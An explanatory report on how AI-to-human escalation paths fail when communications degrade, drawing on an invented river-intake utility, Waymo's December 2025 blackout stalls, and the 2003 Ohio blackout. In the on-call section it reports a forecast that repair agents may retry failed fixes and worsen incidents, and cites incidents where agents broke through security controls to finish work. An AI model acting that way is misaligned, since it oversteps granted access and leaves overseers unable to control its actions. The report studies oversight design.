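# Escalation paths for AI-assisted decisions when communications are degraded

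## What an escalation path is and how communications degrade

An escalation path is the specified route from an AI system's output to a person with the authority to decide, including what happens if that person does not answer. Ordinary automation has long had such routes: a patient monitor sounds and a nurse calls the doctor on duty, or a pump trips and the control room calls an engineer. Unlike these systems, an AI may propose an action as well as report a condition, and it may be able to carry out the action as soon as somebody agrees. Messages then have to get through in both directions. When communications degrade, messages can go missing, arrive late or cut short, wait in queues, or reach a point where they can no longer be trusted. In the worst case, all contact stops.

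### The chain from detection to action

A complete path has seven steps.

1. The AI detects a condition or arrives at a proposal.
2. It composes a message.
3. A channel, such as a phone network or a radio link, carries the message.
4. A person receives the message and acknowledges it.
5. That person decides.
6. The decision travels back.
7. A machine or another person carries the decision out.

Liang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *A2H*, go through all seven in a simulation of their protocol for letting AI agents (programs that carry out multistep tasks) contact people. An agent repairing a faulty online service looks up an engineer called Bob in a registry. It sends him a card on Slack, a workplace messaging service, with the proposed changes and a button to approve a restart. The agent then suspends itself. When Bob clicks the button, the protocol turns his click into a machine-readable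 answer, and the agent restarts the servers. Slack works throughout and Bob answers, so the simulation shows the path in good conditions and tests little beyond that.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) offer a more suspicious way to read the same chain in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*. They draw the activities of human and machine side by side, mark every point where something passes from one to the other, and consider separately how each of these exchanges could fail. In their worked example, a fictional AI recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. The recommendation can reach the screen and still be useless because it keeps changing, makes no sense to the controller, or takes too long to understand. After enough of this, the controller may start to ignore the AI or may accept its sequences without understanding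 them.

Small failure rates add up across an escalation path. If each of the seven steps works 98% of the time and they fail independently, the whole path works about 87% of the time (0.98⁷).

An escalation path can fail at a step other than the human decision. A flood killed more than 100 people in Kerr County, Texas, on 4 July 2025. No AI was involved, but the warning had to pass along much the same chain. At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter asked by radio for a CodeRED, the county's mass alert to residents' phones. In recordings that CBS News reviewed, the dispatcher replied, "Stand by, we have to get that approved with our supervisor." A sergeant approved the request one minute later, but The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that the alert did not go out for another 40 minutes. A designer who timed only the approval would have judged this path to be fast. The sheriff told legislators that the two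 dispatchers on duty were juggling a lot, which may explain the delay.

### Alerts, recommendations and approval requests

Messages on the path call for different responses from the recipient. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) sorts 361 requirements from standards and research papers. It groups alerts and recommendations together as messages that shape a person's choice, separate from plain status data and from commands and permissions. That grouping suits someone drafting requirements, but when links are failing, it is more useful to sort messages by what silence means.

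An alert flags something that needs attention and need not propose an action. If the alert is lost, the hazard goes unseen and nobody knows they missed it. A recommendation proposes an action that a person may accept or refuse. If nobody replies, nothing changes, and the sender cannot tell whether the recommendation was refused or never read. A system sends an approval request when it will not act until a person agrees, so without a reply it keeps waiting.

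Liang and colleagues build this distinction into their protocol. A "permission" message makes the agent pause at once until the person allows or denies the action, while after a "notification" the agent carries on and acknowledgement is optional. Optional acknowledgement is harmless for a report that a task is finished but a poor choice for a warning, because the sender can't tell whether the warning was read or lost. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, adopts the cautious reading of silence as a general rule, so an action proceeds only if every control that applies to it positively allows it. This rule guards against unauthorised acts but not against the harm that waiting can cause, so where delay is dangerous an approval request needs a time limit. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), another proposed design for running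 agents, sets a deadline for each human approval task and gives the reviewer a fixed set of information: the plan, its predicted side effects, the risk, the AI's confidence and the alternatives.

An approval request also needs to go to the accountable human, the named person who has the authority to decide and who answers for the result. Expertise and availability do not make someone accountable. In the simulation with Bob, the agent searches the registry for anyone who knows the relevant software and is listed as "available". Bob's entry also lists him as an approver, but the agent did not search for approvers.

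### An invented example: the river intake

The worked numbers from here on come from an invented case. A water utility draws from a river. An AI monitors the sensors and recommends closing the intake when it suspects contamination. The duty manager is the accountable human and must approve the closure, so the AI's message is an approval request that contains a recommendation.

On a good link, the manager takes two minutes on average to reply. If reply times follow an exponential distribution, in which most replies come quickly and a few take much longer, the share that arrives within *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/2), or about 92% within five minutes. If no authorised person answers in time, the system takes its fallback action, which is to close the intake and draw on a reservoir. The utility can reverse this by reopening the intake.

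The utility and its figures are fictional, but the arrangement is plausible. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies CISA and ASD's ACSC, lists established and potential uses of AI in critical infrastructure, including models that warn operators of early signs of equipment trouble and models that recommend actions. The agencies also say that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there, which is a good reason to have a manager in the path.

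If the utility had built only an alert, a lost message would leave the manager unaware while river water kept flowing in. If an approval request were lost, the water would also keep flowing at first, but the software would have a record that the request was unanswered. A designer can attach a timeout to that record, which is a period after which the system moves to its next step.

### The kinds of degradation

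"Communications failure" suggests a dead line, which is only one of nine conditions that can break the path.

- Total loss means that nothing passes in either direction. When Hurricane Lala passed Hawaiʻi in August 2026, many people on Maui lost power, internet and cell service at once. One of them, according to Maui Now's *Pay for Starlink or ‘climb a hill’* (2026), drove for miles in search of a signal, found none and went home.
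- With intermittent contact some attempts succeed. After the same storm, police on Hawaiʻi Island announced that the emergency number 911 was not working, as Big Island Now's *911 Emergency service number not working in Hawaiʻi County* (2026) reported. A county official gave a different picture to Hawaiʻi Public Radio, in *Hawaiʻi County Civil Defense gives the latest on Lala impacts* (2026): some calls were getting through, and texts often did. A caller whose one attempt fails cannot tell the two situations apart.
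- Delay leaves the message intact but makes it old. A request to close the intake that spends twenty minutes in a queue describes water that has already gone past.
- Low bandwidth lets only a little data through. The words "contamination suspected" arrive; the chart of sensor readings that the manager would like to see before deciding does not.
- Congestion comes from too many people sharing one link. During blackouts in Ukraine, InternetUA's *Блекаут запускає ефект доміно* (2026) explains, home users whose Wi-Fi has died move to the mobile network, and phones show a signal while speeds fall too low for video or large files.
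- A one-way link carries messages out and brings nothing back. Hawaiʻi's counties rely on broadcast radio for emergency notices. When Hurricane Lowell knocked out transmitters on Kauaʻi, a former state senator said in La Nación's *Radio Silence Amid Lowell Reveals Critical Gap In Emergency Plan* that any county notices would not have reached him. Radio itself gives the sender no way to find that out.
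- Untrustworthy messages arrive on time and are wrong. An intruder who tampers with the sensor data can make the AI report clean water, and CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that an AI can also fabricate a plausible falsehood with no intruder involved.
- Overloaded or impaired recipients get the message and cannot deal with it. Kerr County's emergency management coordinator was at home ill on the night of the flood, and slept until about 5:30 a.m., when a colleague's call to his wife woke him.
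- Loss of the AI service can happen while the network and the manager are both in good order. The model that reads the sensors has stopped, no alerts come, and the quiet looks like good news. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* provides for one version of this: when the company supplying the model responds too slowly or fails a health check, the system switches to another supplier, and if the options run out it calls a human or stops.

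An escalation path fails whether a message is undelivered or goes unread because the official is asleep, although network engineers would not ordinarily count the second case as a communications fault. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, therefore argues for evaluating human involvement as a control channel with its own failure modes. Requests for approval can come too often, be too technical, or arrive after the decision that mattered. They can also overload the person who has to answer them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one human, and notes that a question an agent could have settled itself may delay another that only the human can answer.

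A poor connection and an unavailable manager need different remedies. A shorter message is easier to send when bandwidth is low, but a manager who is asleep still won't answer it. A second manager on call could answer instead, but only if they have a signal.

### Why the path fails when people need it most

Hurricane Lala cut power to more than 250,900 customers across Hawaiʻi at its peak. On Hawaiʻi Island, it disrupted radio and telephone communications, and its floods seriously damaged one community's water supply infrastructure. The storm would have forced a water manager there to make urgent decisions while making it harder to hear about them.

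Much of this happens without equipment breaking. T-Mobile, a mobile carrier, attributed most of its disruptions after Lala to the loss of commercial power and only a minority to damage at its cell sites, according to Broadband Breakfast's *T-Mobile Works to Restore Hawaii Network as Lala Recovery Continues* (2026). Backup batteries keep the network running for a while, but not for as long as a calm-weather test would suggest. The Ukrainian account describes a domino effect in which the users who crowd onto the mobile network also drain its batteries faster. A link that works in the first hour of an emergency may therefore fail a few hours later, when the difficult decisions come up.

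The event that degrades communications also raises more questions that need escalating. A storm that muddies the river sets off other alarms at the same utility, so the manager who normally answers in two minutes now has a dozen other calls to take. The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 showed that this problem already affects AI systems in service. More than 1,500 of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA).

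Some outages are unrelated to any emergency. In July 2026 a nationwide T-Mobile failure left phones able to make only emergency calls, and IBTimes UK's *'SOS Only' on T-Mobile Phone?* does not attribute it to a disaster. If all outages were like this, a utility could calculate its risk directly from a link's yearly availability. If the link were up 99% of the time, one request in a hundred would fail to get through.

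Storms invalidate that calculation. Suppose the intake's link is up for 99% of the year, storms fill 2% of the year, and the link is down for 30% of storm time. Storms then account for 0.6 percentage points of the 1% downtime, and in calm weather the link is down only about 0.4% of the time. If half of all suspected contaminations occur during storms, the chance that the link is down when the AI asks for approval is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.004, or about 15%. The supplier's 99% is correct for the year as a whole, but it understates the utility's risk by a factor of about fifteen. The utility needs to know the link's availability during the events that generate requests. The manager's two-minute average also describes an ordinary day, so it needs the same correction.

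## Choosing what is escalated, and having enough people to answer

The manager of the river intake can reply in two minutes only if few other requests are waiting. The number waiting depends on the weather and on which of the AI's outputs the designer chose in advance to send to a person. A system that escalates too few outputs acts on its mistakes without human review, while escalating too many can leave an urgent request waiting behind dozens of trivial ones.

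### When the system should ask

Liang and colleagues published a protocol in February 2026 in which the agent may continue, halt or ask a human at each step. It asks if any one of three conditions is met.

- Low confidence: the probability that the agent assigns to its next planned action falls below a set threshold.
- Irreversible consequences: the next action has effects that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database or transferring funds. The designer flags these actions in advance, and the agent asks every time, however confident it is.
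- Exhausted attempts: the agent goes round in a loop, or uses up its permitted number of reasoning steps without finishing.

In the simulation with Bob, the low-confidence condition applies before the agent proposes a restart. The agent has a repair ready that could go in either of two configuration files, one for the live service and one for a small trial deployment. Its confidence in editing either file is below the 0.8 threshold, so it sends Bob a question with two buttons.

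A confidence threshold misses the errors a model makes with high confidence. Suppose the intake AI makes 1,000 judgements about the river and rates 900 of them above the threshold, with an average confidence of 95%. Even if its confidence is perfectly calibrated, so that judgements rated at 95% are right 95% of the time, 45 of the 900 are wrong and none of those is escalated. If the model is overconfident and only 85% of the 900 are right, 135 are wrong. A higher threshold would catch some of these errors, starting with those rated least confident, but it would also send more requests to people. It could still miss a pollutant that was absent from the training data, because every sensor may read normal and the model may rate the water clean with 99% confidence.

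One confidence threshold for all actions is a poor choice, even for a well-calibrated model. Let *p* be the probability that an action is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *c* the cost of interrupting a person. Asking is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*, or *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*. If an interruption costs the utility $50 and a mistake costs $500, the AI should ask whenever its confidence is below 90%. If a mistake costs $500,000, it should ask below 99.99%. At that point the confidence score hardly matters, and it is simpler to require approval every time, as Liang and colleagues do for irreversible actions. The formula assumes that the person answers correctly and that *c* is fixed, although an interruption costs more in a busy hour.

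Mandatory approval stops a confidently wrong action only if the designer thought to flag it. A limit on reasoning steps stops a stuck agent, but not one that quickly reaches the wrong answer. The designer therefore needs some triggers that don't rely on the model's assessment of its own reliability. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) applies operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, to this problem. It suggests monitoring how close the system is to the edge of its safe range, how often it runs up against a constraint, whether queues are becoming unstable, and how often the precursors of near misses occur. A single breach narrows what the system may do, persistent breaches make it fall back on a more conservative policy, and a sustained high-risk state requires a human to authorise each commitment. At the intake, a much simpler version would check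 the AI's verdict against a fixed limit on water cloudiness and send any disagreement to the manager.

Dai and colleagues recommend setting thresholds by weighing missed detections, false alarms, detection delays and the workload of human reviewers against one another. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure that trade-off. A designer can estimate the first three from tests of the model, but the workload depends on who the reviewers are and what else they are doing.

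### How much one person can handle

Refineries and chemical plants have struggled with overloaded operators for decades, even without AI, and their engineers have quantified the load. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) compiles limits from the American standard ISA-18.2, its international counterpart IEC 62682, and EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of equipment users. In steady operation, each operator console should receive about one alarm every ten minutes, and the centre rates more than two in that time as poor. The reasoning is that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess the situation, act, and see the reading turn back toward normal before handling the next alarm.

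A separate target of at most ten alarms in any ten minutes applies when the plant is in trouble. Above that rate, the operator is in an "alarm flood", which ends only when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in this state. The centre also recommends that about 80% of alarms be low priority and only about 5% high priority, because an operator cannot pick out the urgent ones if most are marked urgent.

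These figures come from large plants with central control rooms, and the centre tells other industries to adjust them. For an AI's requests, the designer has to measure how long the actual decision takes. Confirming that a road junction is clear may take half a minute, while deciding to close a river intake may take more than ten minutes.

Peak alarm rates do more harm than average rates. Before the explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, which injured 26 people, alarms reached the control room every two to three seconds, according to the IChemE Safety Centre. That is 200 to 300 in ten minutes, against a limit of ten. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?*, guidance from the British safety regulator, sets out the principle that every alarm should have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Operators cannot respond that way when alarms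 arrive every few seconds. The harm also outlasts the emergency, because operators who receive too many irrelevant alarms get into the habit of ignoring them.

One way to protect the person who decides is to have someone else screen the warnings first. In the Advance Alert Monitor programme at Kaiser Permanente, an American health-care group, a model flags hospital patients who may be about to deteriorate, and staff screen each warning before it reaches the ward. The ward receives fewer false alarms, but screening adds a step, and warnings may have to wait in the screeners' own queue. If, for example, screening takes five minutes and one warning in four goes on to the ward, the ward's load falls by three quarters, but every genuine warning arrives five minutes later. That trade-off is worthwhile when a condition develops over hours, but dangerous when a patient has stopped breathing.

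### AI agents on the first shift

Software companies face the same overload at night, when alerts can wake their on-call engineers. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, proposes that AI agents take the first shift instead. In his view, companies keep alert thresholds high mainly to ration the engineers' attention. If an agent reads the alerts, another investigation costs almost nothing, so a company can run many more and catch weak signals that it now ignores. The agent would close false alarms with its reasons attached, fix what it can, and page a person only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already assembled.

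Tane is building a company on this idea, so he has an interest in it, but he suggests an easy way to test it. A team picks its noisiest alert and has an agent read the relevant data and post a diagnosis before any engineer looks. After two weeks, the team counts how often the engineers concluded something that the agent had not.

Anthropic, an AI developer, already uses its Claude model in roughly this way for failures in the system that builds and tests its code. Anthropic's *Claude on call* gives an example rule under which Claude pages the on-call engineer if the error rate stays above 2% for more than five minutes and no known software release explains it, and otherwise writes a note in a log. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and most of its fixes are proposals that an engineer reviews before they take effect. The article, which promotes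 a product, acknowledges that Claude is sometimes wrong at first, but it doesn't report how many times Claude failed to page someone when it should have, which is the figure needed to judge any screening step.

The day after Tane's essay appeared, Hochstein (2026) published an objection, *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects agents to handle many incidents, but he worries about the one they can't. To repair anything, the agents need permission to act on live systems without asking. Tane assumes that an agent that can't handle an incident will page someone. Hochstein thinks it may attempt a repair, make matters worse and try again, and that people will become involved only after several failures. They would then face a fault that was already too hard for the agents and that the agents had complicated. They might even have to work against agents that are still trying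 to fix it. He cites recent security incidents at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that agents act in ways people don't anticipate. In those incidents, OpenAI's agents broke through security controls to get their work done.

Hochstein's scenario is a forecast, and he names no on-call incident that has gone this way, but it follows from the gap in the confidence threshold. An agent can page people for novel problems only if it recognises them as novel. If it mistakes a new fault for a familiar one, it will confidently apply the familiar repair.

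Anthropic's arrangement avoids part of the danger because an engineer has to accept most fixes, although a separate agent turns new features up or down without waiting for anyone. A stricter design would limit repair attempts as well as reasoning steps. After one failed repair, the agent would page a person and lose its permission to act. Engineers would have to respond to some faults that a second attempt would have fixed, but they would find the system closer to its original state.

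### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, hundreds of Waymo robotaxis in one city began to need the same kind of help at the same time. A Waymo vehicle treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers halt and take turns. Sometimes its software also sends a request for remote staff, whom Waymo calls agents, to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the vehicle waits until someone replies. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's first account of the event, says that the company introduced these checks out of caution when it was starting out, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

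A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that the first traffic signals went dark at about noon and that several hours passed without notable problems. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their normal number. Replies slowed, and some vehicles waited at dark junctions until an answer came. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the vehicles or recalling them to their depots. Over the whole day, its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. The driving software evidently handled most of the junctions, and the backlog formed because too few people were available to answer the remaining requests.

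A broken connection was another possible cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had also knocked out cellular networks, and presented the episode as an example of robotaxis losing contact with their remote staff. Soon after the blackout, Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* listed this possibility along with two others, that the vehicles might have rejected the advice they received or that the company might have managed its queue of requests badly. Waymo's filing supports the explanation that the queue was overloaded, since it describes requests that arrived but were answered late, though some vehicles may also have lost their connection.

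#### How many vehicles stalled

The previous section's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, from the county transportation authority (SFCTA), needs correcting because it matches the number of stoppages, not vehicles. Waymo reported 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., when only 829 of its vehicles operated there, an average of nearly two stops per vehicle.

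More than 96% of the stops ended with the vehicle driving on by itself. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments as well as itself, infers that as many as 64 stops ended with someone collecting the vehicle.

The total of 1,593 is a rough measure of the backlog. It includes stops for heavy traffic and other ordinary causes, so it overstates how many vehicles were waiting for a confirmation. It also counts a two-minute stop the same as a forty-minute one, and the city has no access to the durations. At a regulators' conference on 9 January, Waymo refused to give even the total, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the figure three weeks later.

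#### The ambulance and the hotline

Another escalation path, from the city to Waymo, failed the same evening. When a robotaxi blocks an emergency vehicle, the city's dispatchers call a Waymo hotline for first responders. According to SFMTA, a dispatcher sent an ambulance at 5:14 p.m., and a disabled Waymo vehicle stopped it on the way. City staff called the hotline at 5:28 to have the vehicle moved and again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another robotaxi blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A dispatcher who reported being on hold about it at 5:45 was still on hold at 5:53.

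Between about 3 and 8 p.m. the dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One person was on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers were also answering about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the mayor eventually contacted Waymo's leadership himself and got through almost at once.

None of this should have surprised the company. On 8 June 2025, the same dispatchers called the hotline five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. On the day of the blackout, firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, and had to spend time moving a Waymo vehicle out of the way.

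Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles began to have trouble. Waymo's staff later explained that their protocol was to let passengers finish their trips, and that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic. Those reasons are understandable. Suspending service did not clear the streets quickly, and the city received the most reports about robotaxis between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension.

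#### The hearing and Waymo's changes

San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. The company apologised. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* quoted its incident-response manager, Sam Cooper, as saying of the hotline, "we did not perform well in that regard". Supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the dispatchers' wait of about 50 minutes with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to say how long its disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic, when it would have more capacity to respond, or how many remote staff it had relative to its fleet.

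Waymo described several changes, including an internal alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a system for deciding which problems to deal with first. It has also given hotline staff more training and promised the city an open line during large emergencies. Most importantly, the company can now mark a whole district as blacked out. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a Waymo product director as saying that vehicles that meet dark signals in such a district do not need to contact remote assistance.

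This last change prevents the surge, but it also removes a human check that Waymo once considered worth having. The best evidence that the vehicles can manage without that check is the 7,000 signals they crossed during the blackout, but Waymo did not report in either of its accounts how many of those crossings an agent had confirmed.

### The people who answer the robotaxis

Two weeks before the hearing, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) had already reported that about 70 remote-assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which works out to about one agent for every 43 vehicles. The figures date from 17 February 2026 and cover all of Waymo's cities, so they don't show how many agents were available to San Francisco on the night of the blackout. The agents answer questions that vehicles send, but they don't drive the vehicles or watch them continuously.

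*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares Waymo with six other American developers of self-driving vehicles. Only Waymo had remote staff overseas. They make up half of its remote workforce and need a local driving licence but not an American one. Signals from Waymo's vehicles take about 150 milliseconds to reach staff in the United States and 250 to reach those abroad. Across the industry, the average one-way delay ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds.

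The senator's office treats these delays as a safety risk. It cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance. For a vehicle already stopped at a dark junction, an extra tenth of a second is trivial compared with several minutes in a queue.

Wrong answers are a more serious concern. All seven companies told the senator that their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice, but federal accident investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. More agents would shorten the queue but could not guarantee correct answers, and the vehicle may not catch the errors.

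All the companies also refused to tell the senator how often their vehicles need help. Without that number, a staffing ratio means very little. Suppose each request takes an agent 30 seconds. If every vehicle sends one request an hour, an agent covering 43 vehicles is busy for about a third of the time. If every vehicle sends a request after every five minutes of driving, the same 43 vehicles need nearly four agents.

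### A worked example: 1,000 vehicles and 40 agents

A hypothetical fleet can illustrate a surge in requests numerically. It has 1,000 vehicles and 40 agents, or one agent for every 25 vehicles, which is more agents per vehicle than Waymo has. An agent takes 30 seconds to answer each request. During a blackout, every vehicle sends a request after each five minutes of driving and stays stopped until it gets an answer.

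If an agent were always free, each vehicle would repeat a 5.5-minute cycle, with five minutes of driving and half a minute with an agent. The fleet would then send 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182, requests a minute. Each request takes half a minute of an agent's time, so handling them all would take about 91 agents.

The company has 40 agents, who together can answer 80 requests a minute. Answering every vehicle once takes 1,000 / 80 = 12.5 minutes, so the average cycle must lengthen to 12.5 minutes. Driving and answering take 5.5 of those minutes, and the vehicle spends the other seven waiting. At any moment, about 400 vehicles are driving, 40 are with an agent, and 560 are stopped in the street waiting for one.

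On an ordinary day, each vehicle sends one request after every 15 minutes of driving, so the cycle lasts 15.5 minutes. The fleet sends about 65 requests a minute, which keeps 32 agents busy on average. With 40 on duty, most vehicles get an answer at once and the others wait a few seconds.

The invented fleet changes quickly from one state to the other. If the blackout begins suddenly and requests come at random moments, about 350 vehicles are waiting after five minutes and about 480 after ten. Waymo suspended its service roughly 55 minutes after its requests surged. Its queue may well have grown more gradually, but in the invented fleet the queue would have reached its full length long before a decision made that late.

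#### Why the average misleads

If blackout conditions apply for 1% of the year, the average number of agents needed is 0.99 × 32.3 + 0.01 × 90.9, or about 33. By that average, a company with 40 agents would seem to have a comfortable margin.

That margin would be real if the vehicles ran into difficulties independently. Each would spend 1% of its time in a difficult spell, so about ten of the 1,000 would be in one at any moment, and the agents would hardly notice. A blackout puts the whole fleet into a difficult spell at once. The yearly average is the same in both cases, but in a blackout more than half the fleet comes to a standstill. The yearly availability figure for the intake's link hid its storm outages in the same way.

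The real situation could easily be worse than this calculation. In the model, a waiting vehicle does no further damage. Smith pointed out that in San Francisco, some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, which then could not have moved even with an answer. He also suspects that companies in this industry have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, and that these can cause spiralling delays beyond those from a staff shortage.

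#### Comparing the remedies

The fleet's operator could respond in several ways. The table gives the effect of each on its own, under the blackout conditions above.

| Remedy | Effect on the invented fleet | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer requests: 15 minutes of driving between them instead of 5 | 40 agents are enough and the queue disappears | Vehicles make more decisions without a human check |
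| Triage: the most urgent 5% of requests go first | Urgent requests get an answer within seconds; the rest wait about 7.4 minutes | The agents clear no more requests than before |
| Reserve staff: 51 extra agents | The queue clears once they are at work | If they need 20 minutes to start, about 550 vehicles are already waiting |
| Grouping: one answer covers all vehicles at a junction for five minutes, with 200 dark junctions | At most 40 answers a minute, which 20 agents can give | One wrong answer affects every vehicle at that junction |
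| A smaller fleet: 560 vehicles leave the road | 40 agents can just keep up with the other 440 | Passengers lose their rides, and the vehicles need somewhere to go |

Reducing the number of requests is the most effective option and the least expensive. Forty agents can keep up on average once each vehicle drives for 12 minutes between requests, which is less than the ordinary 15. But the designer has to establish before a blackout which requests are safe to drop.

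Grouping requests keeps a human check with a fraction of the work, because one person looks at a junction once instead of dozens of times. Waymo can now go further by marking a district as blacked out, so that one judgement about the power supply replaces many about individual junctions. The risk grows in proportion, because if that judgement is wrong, or the power has come back since it was made, the mistake affects every vehicle in the district. A grouped answer therefore needs a boundary and an expiry time.

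Triage can't make up for a shortage of agents, but it determines which requests wait. Agents should help a car that is blocking an ambulance before one that is blocking nothing. But a vehicle at a dark junction may have no way to tell that an ambulance three streets away needs to get past. In San Francisco, the dispatchers knew when an ambulance needed to get past, but they were on hold. Triage in such a fleet therefore needs a separate line for the emergency services, answered by staff who don't also handle the ordinary queue.

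Reserve staff have to start early to be of use, so a company that waits for complaints or a long queue will call them too late. In the invented fleet, requests jump from about 65 to more than 190 a minute at the start of the blackout, when hardly any vehicles are waiting yet. An alarm on the rate of requests, like the one Waymo has since introduced, would go off at that point. It could also prompt the operator to stop sending out new vehicles while the reserves are logging in.

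The utility with the river intake has one manager instead of 40 agents, but it can use the same remedies. When a storm disturbs a dozen sensors, the AI can send one request that lists them all. A request to close the intake can go ahead of a question about a faulty gauge. The utility can call in a second manager when the storm warning arrives, while the first still has time to explain the situation.

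## Noticing that alerts have stopped arriving

A manager with a dozen requests waiting at least knows that the AI is working. But if the AI monitoring a river intake has sent nothing since breakfast, the manager can't tell from the screen whether the water is clean, the AI has stopped, or its messages are getting lost.

The rarer the alerts, the longer a failure that stops them can go unnoticed. If a refinery console receives alarms at random, on average one every ten minutes, the chance of a normal hour without one is e^(−6), or about 0.25%, so a silent hour would look odd. If an intake AI sends an average of one request a week, also at random, about 87% of days (e^(−1/7)) pass without one even when the system is working. Cutting needless escalations to spare the manager therefore also makes a failed system harder to notice.

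### The quiet control room in Ohio

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to roughly 50 million people in the United States and Canada. It began in northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran part of the grid. No AI was involved, but the operators depended on software to alert them to trouble, much as the intake's manager does. The last valid alarm reached them at 14:14. The alarm program then stalled on a single event, and new data built up until it overflowed the memory set aside for it. Software like this can monitor its own alarm function, but FirstEnergy's did not.

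At 14:41 the server that hosted the alarm program failed. Its software, including the stalled alarm program, moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Each failure triggered a page to the company's IT staff, who began repairing the servers without telling the control room. By 15:08 they had restarted the main server, and its diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarm program was still frozen. The IT staff learned this from a control-room operator at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm.

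In the meantime, three high-voltage lines had touched overgrown trees and shut off, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. People outside the control room could see that something was wrong. At 14:32 a neighbouring utility, AEP, phoned about a shared line that had cut out and come back five minutes earlier. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Calls followed from regional grid coordinators and from a nuclear plant, whose operator said at 15:42, "I'm still getting a lot of voltage spikes and swings on the generator". The control room operators relied on their outdated picture of the grid and discounted these reports. By 15:46 the only remedy left was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late. Another major line failed at 16:06, and the blackout spread out of control.

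FirstEnergy's system kept collecting accurate data all afternoon and sending them to its neighbours. If the operators had known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the displays by hand, though slowly and with difficulty. But several paper charts were misleading because their pens kept drawing a straight line at the last valid measurement as the paper scrolled. The American and Canadian investigators found no sign that any operator noticed this.

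The regional coordinator, MISO, also had a tool stop running and did not notice at first. Shortly after noon, an analyst needed to fix a fault in the program that estimates the state of the grid, so he turned off the setting that ran it automatically every five minutes. He fixed the fault, forgot to turn the setting back on, and went to lunch. His colleagues discovered this at about 14:40, but wrong information about another line then kept the program from working properly for most of the next hour.

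The broken alarm program explains only part of the disaster. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the body that oversees the grid's reliability, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and explicitly excludes "the alarm processor failed" as a cause. Nobody had trimmed the trees, and the investigators judged the operators poorly prepared for emergencies. A test alert sent every minute, with a warning after three misses, would have fixed neither problem, but it would have alerted the operators to the alarm failure at about 14:17, giving them some 48 minutes before the first of the three lines failed.

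### Heartbeats, watchdogs and test alerts

A heartbeat is a regular signal whose absence shows that the sender or the link may have failed. The intake's software could send one to the manager's console every ten seconds, and the console would sound a warning if they stopped, so the manager would not have to notice the silence.

A watchdog timer does a similar job inside a single machine. It is a countdown, often on a separate chip, that working software keeps resetting. If the countdown reaches zero, the timer restarts the computer. This requires neither a network nor a person, but a restart helps only if it clears the fault. FirstEnergy's restart at 15:08 did not clear it. The company and its supplier worked out only after the blackout that the entire control system had needed a cold restart.

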